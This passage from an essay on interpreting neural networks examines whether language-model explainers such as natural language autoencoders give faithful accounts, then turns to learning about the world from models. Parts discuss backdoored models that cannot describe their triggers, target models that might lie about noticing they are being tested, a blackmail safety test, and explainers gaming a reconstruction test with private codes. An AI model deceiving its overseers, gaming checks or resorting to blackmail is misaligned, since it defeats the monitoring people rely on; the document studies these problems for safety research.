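2. They cannot follow how the explainer $E$ arrives at its explanation $g$ either.
3. They therefore have reason to believe $g$ only if something other than their grasp of $E$ supports it.
4. That support comes either from another explainer, which accounts for what $E$ does, or from a check that does not rely on an explainer they cannot follow.
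5. If the other explainer is as opaque as $E$, steps 2 to 4 apply to it as well.

So a series of opaque explainers, however long, never supports $g$ by itself. A check is needed at some point, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) give a useful standard for it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The check must be able to refute the explanation, and it must be one that the explainer could not have adapted to during training.

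This argument only rules out believing an explainer because its explanations are well written or because a similar explainer agrees with it. People reasonably trust plenty of things they can't follow, and Doboszewski and Elder defended opaque methods in black hole imaging on the condition that other methods check the results.

A short decision tree ends the regress immediately. Anyone can apply the rule "approve if the job is stable" to an applicant, submit the same applicant to the lender's model and compare the two answers. The rule turns out to work for people who haven't moved and to fail for movers. Nobody has to trust the algorithm that produced the tree, and it wouldn't matter if a large language model had written it. (Matching decisions don't prove that the lender's model relies on the job, but someone can change only the job and run the model again, which takes no explainer either.)

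A language model might explain another model's behavior with the sentence "the model is planning to end the line with 'rabbit'." This sentence doesn't specify what the explained model would output for a given input. To test it, someone has to work out what that model would do if the sentence were true and what it would do otherwise. Until they run the test, their only reason to believe the sentence is their trust in the language model that wrote it.

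Building the explainer from a copy of the target model may create further problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given phrase, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation does not contain. They also discuss models with a planted backdoor, a secret trigger that sets off bad behavior. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it, and a verbalizer made from that model could also be unable to describe it.

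Reconstruction is only partly the independent check that the argument requires. It compares the rebuilt activation with the real one, which the verbalizer can't alter, but the reconstructor is another opaque network trained alongside the verbalizer. If training leads the two networks to share a code, the score will be high whatever the words mean to anyone else.

### A code that identifies without describing

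Suppose that one layer of the lender's network holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant has a stable job and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if they have recently moved and 0 if not. An autoencoder trained on this layer could learn the following code:

| Applicant | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job, recent move | (1, 1) | "Unstable job, no recent move" | (1, 1) |
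| Stable job, no recent move | (1, 0) | "Unstable job, recent move" | (1, 0) |
| Unstable job, recent move | (0, 1) | "Stable job, no recent move" | (0, 1) |
| Unstable job, no recent move | (0, 0) | "Stable job, recent move" | (0, 0) |

Every statement is false, but the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 because every reconstruction is perfect. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the four descriptions with the four types of applicant, and all of them score 1 because a reconstructor can learn to undo any pairing. Only one pairing is true of every applicant, and nine give every applicant a wrong description.

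The refused applicant would notice this mistake, because people know whether they have a job, but could not detect a false claim about the network itself. The two networks described earlier make identical decisions, but one stores the four types of applicant separately and the other counts how many of the two facts are true. If we add "the network is counting" to each true description of an applicant, the reconstructor can ignore the extra words, so the score is still 1 even if the activations come from the network that stores the types separately.

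Šekrst and Geld divide such a description into two parts. An *identifying* clause picks out which internal state the model is in, and a *characterizing* clause describes what that state does. In their example, the identifying clause is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the characterizing clause is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt activation away from the real one. A good score therefore shows that a description contains enough information to find the state, but the description can still be wrong about what the state does.

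Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed Opus 4.6's answers, which might suggest that the characterizing words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but interpret it more cautiously. The new word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and the model reacted when researchers pushed it in that direction. The same push could have worked whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. Their interpretation seems right. The experiment is still informative, but only because the researchers changed the target model and observed its answers, which the reconstruction score doesn't involve.

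A simpler approach would be to ask the target model whether it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer partly because the target model might lie. Training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words, so it may report honestly where the target model would not. Šekrst and Geld reply that a complete record of a state can still misdescribe what the state does, and that sincere people make the same mistake. They cite an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces on some trials and asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. The experimenters could tell because they had recorded the original choices, but there is usually no such record for checking an explainer's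 claims about a model's reasons.

### How often the descriptions are false

A *confabulation* is a fluent statement by an explainer that is false of the target model or its input. Statements about the input are easier to check because researchers have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary passages and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the checkable claims and compare them with the passage.

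General claims were true much more often than specific ones. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, against 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer gave the correct subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were related to the passage.

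Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, which supports the researchers' habit of looking for repeated themes. But the repetitions aren't independent evidence, because neighboring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all. Under the false code above, the refused applicant's activation would produce the same false description every time.

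The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to help much in judging individual claims. Šekrst and Geld add that one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the passage instead of whether it is true, since true claims about a passage are usually the closest. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as training continued, though it should have fallen if training rewarded truth.

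All of these figures are for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's processing, such as "the model worked out the answer earlier", which people most want from an explainer.

Activation oracles confabulate too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a rationale about making a brand name memorable. The researchers found such errors harder to interpret than a verbalizer's, because an oracle can build a story around the question it is asked.

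### Starting an explainer on false statements

The loss does not favor the true code for the lender's applicants over the 23 others. A real autoencoder might still be fairly truthful, because both of its models were already trained on English and start from sensible summaries written by Claude. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the outcome depends on those summaries.

They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 documents. For the normal version, Claude wrote the starting summaries as in the original method. For the other version, they told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Both versions then received the same training. Another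 Claude model split each version's descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged each claim against the passage.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after learning from Claude's statements | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after learning from Claude's statements | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

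"Plausible" here means true of the passage. The researchers avoided the word "true" because a statement can be true of a passage without describing what the model computes.

The false start seriously hurt the explainer's performance at first, but further training almost eliminated this effect. After that training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal explainer, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

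The same researchers also planted irrelevant content by ending all of Claude's summaries with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, or 12% of the run. When they had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the summaries instead, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. The descriptions had a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation waste space. Training would therefore probably remove a constant clause like "the network is counting" as well. But the length limit doesn't create the same pressure to remove a false statement that varies with the activation, since that statement helps to identify the activation.

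The experiment is strong evidence that a description can have a high reconstruction score without being mostly true, but it doesn't show that explainers with a normal start are as bad as the one that began with falsehoods. The normal Qwen explainer made plausible claims about 11 times as often as that one, and the explainer for Opus 4.6 does far better than both, even though its FVE is only 0.61.

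After training on reconstruction, only about one in 13 of the normal Qwen explainer's claims was plausible, a smaller share than before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline in the Claude models, possibly because the Qwen model and its dataset were smaller.

A description that is almost entirely false may still identify an activation because its few true words provide most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. The researchers also trained an autoencoder whose starting summaries covered only the end of each passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the falsehoods may follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode, as in the lender's table.

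*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in a separate audit of the reconstruction test. Models passed the test by conveying only the gist or by using private codes, and training aimed at the test led them to game it or collapse.

### Checks from outside the explainer

Defenders of these tools can reply that careful researchers don't rely on the reconstruction score. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them in other ways, and these differ in how independent they are and in what they cost:

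| Check | What decides the result | Independent of the explainer? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target model's activations and observe its output | The target model's behavior | Mostly | Internal access and an experiment for each claim |
| Predict what the target model will do with new inputs | The target model's behavior | Yes | Working out a prediction that could fail |
| Compare with another interpretability method | A second trained tool | Partly | Training the second tool and interpreting its results |
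| Search the training data | The data | Yes | Access to the data and time to search it |

**Intervention** produced the best evidence for the Dallas example. It depends slightly on the explainer, which helps decide what to change. In the rhyme experiment, for example, the reconstructor converted the edited description into the change applied to the target model. But the researchers observed the result in the target model itself, and predictions based on a wrong description of the plan would tend to fail.

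Šekrst and Geld want researchers to routinely edit a characterizing clause in the explanation and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score never supported that clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does, researchers can test the clause by steering the target model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations.

They expect this to take little effort once the autoencoder has located the state. That may be optimistic, because a failed intervention is hard to interpret. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the activation outright failed on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier research had found the plan. A true description could therefore fail the test because someone chose the wrong layer.

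Predicting new behavior tests an explanation without requiring access to the model's internals, and the explainer can't influence the result. It is hard, though, to find a prediction that people wouldn't have made without the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use descriptions of a model's activations to work out information the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though on one test only from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so a correct answer doesn't show that the explainer offers more than reading the text would.

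Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the verbalizer's descriptions. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately, so it can't have adapted to the verbalizer. But a person or a language model has to label its features, and a language model may have the same biases in interpretation as the verbalizer. The descriptions also tend to be more specific than the features. An active feature for the Russian language would support the claim that the model represents something Russian, but not that it represents the user as a Russian speaker. Attribution graphs can show how a feature affects a particular answer, but they require a great deal of human work for each prompt.

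**Searching the training data** is the most independent of these checks, because the explainer has no influence on what the files contain. It confirmed the hypothesis about replies in the wrong language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoder to study why Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a math problem when its written working kept arriving at 24. They suspected that the model had memorized a wrong answer, and they report that the autoencoder's descriptions helped them trace the behavior to its training data. But this check works only for behavior that leaves a recognizable trace in the data, and outsiders can rarely search a company's training data.

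### Training explainers to invent less

Researchers can also try to make explainers more truthful from the start. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method in which an explainer turns an activation back into the text that produced it. A separate language model, which sees only the rebuilt text, then answers questions about the original text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the rebuilt text lacked the necessary information.

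Zhao and colleagues first trained the explainer to rebuild short texts. They then had it make eight attempts at each text and scored them on general meaning, specific facts, and names and numbers. They used these scores to train it to prefer high-scoring attempts to low-scoring ones. This preference training substantially improved its answers on the main tests. After several rounds, though, more than a quarter of the texts it rebuilt from one model's activations were mostly repeated phrases.

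A test of AVPO on unfamiliar material used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Three rival explainers, including an activation oracle, made up a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. The rivals probably did worse because they had learned to answer questions directly, so they supplied a name whenever someone asked for one. Preference training is a less likely explanation, since AVPO's rate was only 6% before that training began.

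AVPO mostly avoided false names by giving no name. It gave the right name in only 3% of cases, and when it did give a name, the name was still wrong about three times in four. Preference training also reduced its accuracy about the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same score as a model given no information about the patient.

This is progress, because an explainer that leaves gaps is safer than one that fills them with made-up content. But although the error rate is lower, readers still can't tell whether a particular sentence is wrong. Zhao and colleagues could score the attempts because they had the original texts, but nobody has a similar answer key for claims about how a model processes a text.

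*Train the Model, Not the Reader* recommends changing the target model instead. Its method, RECAP, trains the target model so that probes can recover content that the developers chose in advance. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from an activation. In a small test environment, the share of the chosen content that an auditor could cover with probes rose from 37% to 100%. At a larger scale, a probe also ranked an explainer's true claims above its false ones.

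This method comes closer to ending the regress because a probe is much simpler than a language model. But it covers only the content that developers thought to choose, and it requires them to retrain the target model. The experiments also include a model with just 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the models that companies most need to monitor.

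### Where the checks run out

Šekrst and Geld's most troubling point is that independent checks are hardest to find in the cases for which people want these tools. Researchers can test a claim about rhymes in several ways, but if a description suggests that a released model has a hidden goal, they have no record of the model's real goals to compare it with. Auditors of the model with 47 quirks could check their findings only because other researchers had trained the quirks into it. Success in such audits gives an explainer a track record, but that record is relevant to other models only if motives that arise by accident resemble the planted ones.

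Research on whether models know they are being tested illustrates the problem, because there is no record of what Opus 4.6 believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared safety tests with ordinary use and made test prompts more realistic. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt announcing a test. The signs of awareness in the descriptions generally changed in the expected direction.

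Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it need not be a belief. A state that registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could change in the same way. This is a good reply to the evidence from realistic prompts and ordinary use. It is less convincing for the pushes, which were derived by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not, so formatting probably had little to do with the difference. Even so, the pushes may have made the model represent the topic of testing without making it believe it was being tested.

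The autoencoder also missed suspicions of being tested that the model had put in writing. In one safety test, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that the situation looked like a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned this suspicion in fewer conversations than the model's replies did. This was partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long reply, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the open statements did not mention a test. If the descriptions mention no suspicion or hidden goal, a regulator should therefore not conclude that the model has none.

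Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using such descriptions as evidence. Researchers should test at least a sample of the characterizing claims by intervention. They should put identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields and mark untested characterizations as hypotheses. They should also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. For exploratory work, the separate fields and the error rate may be enough. In an audit, no characterization should enter the record until it has passed an intervention test.

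It is prudent to assume that the published error rate is a lower bound for claims about processing. This is only an assumption, because such claims could be true more often than claims about the text even though they are harder to check. For Opus 4.6, it would mean presuming that about three-quarters of the detailed claims about processing are wrong until someone tests them.

Despite these faults, Anthropic sees a growing need for tools that look inside its models, partly because the alternatives may be getting worse. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems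 this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what models write may therefore catch fewer problems, and Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly.

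## From explaining the model to explaining the world

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a melanoma classifier describes the network rather than melanoma. Many scientists nevertheless hope to use such explanations to learn about the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin list studies in neuroscience, physics, medicine, economics and other fields that apply SHAP and similar methods to trained models to learn about the phenomena the models predict. Philosophers disagree about what an inference from model to phenomenon requires, and a few scientific cases can be used to test their views.

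### Opacity or missing evidence

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that link uncertainty (weak evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon) limits what we can learn from a network more than opacity does.

Sullivan starts with a simple model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether people's own preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism. Two types of coins on a checkerboard represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would stay put with only 30% of its neighbors of its own type.

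This is a *how-possibly* explanation, an account of how something could come about. A *how-actually* explanation gives the actual causes. Schelling's model couldn't provide one until many years later, when researchers found some evidence that such preferences affect where people move. They had to get this evidence by studying people rather than the coins in the model. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all real segregation, the model would not explain any actual city, however well we understood it.

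Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer |
| Deep Patient | Future diseases, from medical records | Mixed: some patterns may reflect doctors' decisions |
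| Face classifier | Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak: many of the features are cultural |

Deep Patient predicted many diseases well but had trouble with diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that a record of a test is not informative. This suggests that for other diseases the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which indicate a doctor's suspicion rather than a cause of illness.

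Given five photographs of each person, the face classifier correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But they noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that we can learn nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the network, despite its accuracy.

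These cases are good evidence that link uncertainty matters, but they don't show that opacity is unimportant, because opacity is the same in all three. To test whether opacity matters, we would need models with equally good links to the world but different degrees of opacity.

Räz and Beisbart reply, as Oh and Jin report, that how-possibly explanations give at most a weak form of understanding, in which someone grasps connections within a subject, perhaps only statistical ones, without knowing the real mechanism. Opaque networks can clearly provide this weak understanding. Knowing why a disease develops is more demanding, and ignorance of the network hinders it, because a network can be right for the wrong reasons.

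Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, develops the point with weather forecasting. Weyn and colleagues trained networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading European forecasting model, although they built in almost no meteorology. Later networks have outperformed the traditional models. A forecaster who learns from a network that a storm is coming doesn't yet understand why it is coming. To understand that, the forecaster must accept a roughly correct explanation, with some justification, and be able to draw further conclusions from it. The network might contain such an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept it or use it. Beisbart adds that they may still extract useful information from the network through a longer investigation.

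Opacity and link uncertainty are also hard to separate. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call link uncertainty a special kind of opacity. In their view, even someone who knows everything about a model's code doesn't know the reasons for its predictions unless they know which regularities in the world it has picked up.

The Deep Patient case partly supports both sides. Researchers have to explain the network to find out whether it relies on doctors' suspicions, but they also have to know how hospitals work to recognize that a test order reflects a suspicion. Explaining a model can therefore reduce link uncertainty, but only for someone who already knows something about the phenomenon.

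*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) brings the two positions closer. Sullivan argues that scientists need both better external evidence for the model and more transparency about its inferences when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

### Trusting a result without an explanation

Scientists don't always need to know why a model works. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm tends to produce true outputs over the relevant range of cases. Evidence of this reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and how a research community assesses and accepts results. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope. Biologists rely on the laws of optics used to build it, their own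 knowledge of what they are looking at, and colleagues who can accept or reject an observation.

A model's accuracy alone is not enough to support a claim about the world. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. To check that the network hadn't just memorized the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

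Durán replies that the network's success at sorting these photographs is no reason to believe that a face shows whether someone is a criminal. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing suitable data and settings. Looking inside the network wouldn't justify the belief either. A list of the facial measurements it used would describe how it sorted the photographs but give no reason to think that those measurements indicate crime. Durán does mention that an explanation could provide grounds for rejecting the network, by revealing that it uses nothing a criminologist would consider relevant.

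Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of this but object that an algorithm has no reliability of this kind by itself, because whether its output leads to true beliefs also depends on who reads it. If a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may be certain that it is a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how often the beliefs must be true depends on what is morally at stake.

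Computational reliabilism explains why a doctor may be justified in believing a melanoma classifier's diagnosis without knowing how it works. It doesn't justify any claim about why moles become malignant, and scientists usually want claims of this kind from an explanation of their model.

### Why passing both tests is not enough

Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't justify such a claim by themselves, even if both are perfect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

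1. Reliability compares predictions with outcomes and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither test uses any information about *how* the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
2. Two models can therefore do equally well on both tests although only one of them works the way the phenomenon does.
3. So doing well on both tests doesn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

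A falling ball illustrates the second step. If gravity accelerates the ball by 10 meters per second every second, and we ignore air resistance, it falls 5 meters in one second, 20 in two and 45 in three. One model squares the number of seconds and multiplies by 5. Another keeps track of a speed, which starts at zero. For each second it adds the current speed plus 5 to the distance, and then raises the speed by 10. The two models always agree:

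$$5 \times 3^2 \;=\; 45 \;=\; 5 + 15 + 25$$

Two models perfectly predict the motion of a ball that falls without interruption. A faithful explanation of one is that it squares the time, and of the other that it builds up speed. Real balls build up speed, but we can't learn this from the models' scores.

To find out, someone has to intervene on a ball, for example by catching it after two seconds and immediately letting it go again. In the next second it falls only 5 meters, so it has fallen 25 meters in total. The second model can represent the catch by resetting the speed to zero, but the first has no speed to reset and would still give 45 meters. The experiment settles the matter because it tests the ball itself. Explaining either model's arithmetic in more detail would not have helped.

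Models in medicine can go wrong in a similar way. Oh and Jin discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. Saliency maps indicated that they relied partly on the lungs, but also on the edges of the image and the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the maps were accurate. The markers helped because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where this was no longer true, the networks lost about half their performance.

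The saliency maps highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. Researchers could tell them apart only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. This knowledge is the premise from outside the model. Without it, they could have reported the markers as a new sign of infection.

Testing at other hospitals exposed the markers, but some misleading features may predict the diagnosis everywhere researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position a patient for an X-ray may be one, because it was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick and healthy patients are always positioned differently, a network that detects posture makes the same predictions as one that detects disease. Testing on more of these patients won't show which network researchers have. Testing on a sick patient positioned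 like a healthy one would, but researchers may have to create that case by altering an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone alike. To do either, they have to know something about the disease or the ward.

One reply is that researchers could build a network that has to compute its answer through steps they already know to be causes of the disease, so that a faithful explanation would describe something real. Oh and Jin accept this but point out that the researchers supplied those steps and didn't discover them from the model. The network may also carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in the body.

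This is correct, but it is less of a problem for science than it sounds. Scientists also bring assumptions to microscopes and clinical trials, and people who build some structure into a model can still learn something new from it. Doboszewski and Elder describe an argument of this kind by Meskhidze about cosmology, where researchers use machine learning alongside simulations that already contain the physics of how large structures form. Meskhidze argues that these researchers gain understanding because the learned models build on those simulations.

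Oh and Jin also say that perfect reliability and faithfulness leave the question of structure "exactly where it stood". That may be too strong. If most models that predict well under very different conditions worked like the things they predict, good predictions would be some evidence, though not proof, of a shared structure. But this argument needs independent evidence that most of these models do work this way, and neither test provides it.

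### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work (a how-possibly explanation), if the suggestion fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested empirically.

Zednik and Boelsen had already defended explanation methods as tools for exploration. They describe three uses. A heatmap or a set of SHAP values can point to a regularity that nobody had noticed. Counterfactual explanations can suggest causes. An account of how a trained network performs a task, such as recognizing objects, can suggest an algorithm that the brain might use for the same task.

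Their example of a suggested cause is hypothetical. Being overweight contributes to type 2 diabetes, but many overweight people never develop it. Suppose researchers ask what changes would lower the diabetes risk that Deep Patient predicts for a patient, and the answers repeatedly combine weight loss with the absence of sleep apnea. The researchers might then test whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people who also have sleep apnea.

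Zednik and Boelsen admit that such inferences are "insecure". As with the prescriptions in Páez's diabetes example, a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient. (Policymakers face the same problem when they treat a predictor as something they should change.)

Zednik and Boelsen therefore disagree with Oh and Jin less than they seem to. Almost any clear hypothesis can be tested in some way, so Oh and Jin's condition for a how-possibly explanation is easy to meet. A more useful question is how often these hypotheses turn out to be true. Laboratories can test only a few of their ideas, so an explainer that produces a hundred plausible suggestions could waste a lot of their time. To judge its value, we would want to compare the share of its suggestions that survive testing with the share for ideas scientists come up with in other ways.

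Before writing with Jin, Oh made a more ambitious defense of post hoc explanation. Oh argues that an explanation can give scientists knowledge if they state the limits within which it is true and then test what it suggests. Oh calls the first condition *bounded factivity* and discusses the second as *mediated understanding*. To meet the second, researchers draw a hypothesis from the explanation and test it on the phenomenon, and the result helps them choose what to examine in the model next.

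Oh's main example is research on type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, later published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They trained networks to recognize the disease in stained sections of the human pancreas and used several explanation methods to see which parts of the tissue the networks relied on. The disease affects the pancreas's islets, small clusters of cells that make hormones. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network instead relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue.

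The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets. The researchers then measured the distance in micrometers between islets and fat cells, and compared it in people with and without diabetes using a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and differences between groups of samples. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, which suggested that signals from the fat cells might impair the islets.

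Several premises came from outside the network. Existing knowledge of the pancreas guided the choice of six stains, which determined what the network could detect. Biologists also knew that neighboring cells can influence one another through chemical signals, so the hypothesis was plausible. Most importantly, the researchers measured the distances in tissue, so a reader can accept that islets are closer to fat cells in diabetes without trusting the network or its explanation.

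Oh presents the study as an advance in understanding how the disease develops. The distance seems to be a real finding, and the explanations helped the researchers find it, but the proposed cause is still only a how-possibly explanation. The disease might change the tissue around the islets, or something else might affect both. The statistical tests Oh describes can't distinguish these possibilities, though an experiment that exposed healthy islets to signals from fat cells might.

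The unexpected role of alpha and delta cells calls for similar caution. The network predicts diabetes better from these cells than from beta cells. This makes them a better sign of the disease in these images, but it does not show that they cause it.

Oh's two conditions are sensible, but the testing matters more. Oh concedes that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so it is unclear how a researcher would decide whether an explanation's limits are narrow enough. This hardly matters in the diabetes study, because the researchers replaced the explanation with a measurement.

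### Looking for Newton's law in a network

Planetary motion is a good test because we already know the law that explains it. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits very accurately as ellipses, but couldn't explain their shape. Isaac Newton later did so with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Researchers have tried to find out whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

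In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted the law from a network. They used NASA data on the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

The network contained a part that computed a force between each pair of bodies, and it had one adjustable number for each body. It predicted the acceleration of body $i$ by adding up the forces on it and dividing by that body's number:

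$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \neq i} F_{ij}, \qquad F_{ji} = -F_{ij}$$

The network had to learn how the force depends on distance and what the numbers $m_i$ should be. But dividing by $m_i$ imposes Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so the numbers behave like masses. Making the two forces in each pair equal and opposite imposes Newton's third law.

After training, the researchers took out the part that computed the force and fitted a formula to it by *symbolic regression*. This method searches through combinations of variables and arithmetic operations for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. In effect, the formula is a global surrogate for one part of the network. The search tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity:

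$$\vec F = -\,\frac{G\,M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

Since the vector $\vec r$ has length $r$, the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network did. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months because small errors built up. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

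The researchers compared the formula and the network with real orbits from the last three years. Where the two disagreed, the formula was usually closer to the truth, so a surrogate that copied the network more faithfully would have been less accurate. This is odd if an explanation is only meant to copy the model. The researchers found the law by matching a formula to the network, but their evidence for it was its fit to the real orbits.

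Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their discovery was possible only because of the assumptions they made. They assumed Newton's second and third laws, and that the force depends on bodies' relative positions, not their absolute ones. They also randomly rotated the data so that no direction in space would be special, chose coordinates that made learning easier, and preferred short formulas. They then had only to find how the force depends on mass and distance. That is still an important discovery, but a much smaller one than working out mechanics from a table of positions.

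Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried an approach with far fewer assumptions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned only to predict the next position in each sequence. The $R^2$ of its predictions, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

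They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force is a simple function of the masses and the distance. Even when given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five separate samples. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

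$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\, m_1)\big)$$

Three of the five didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

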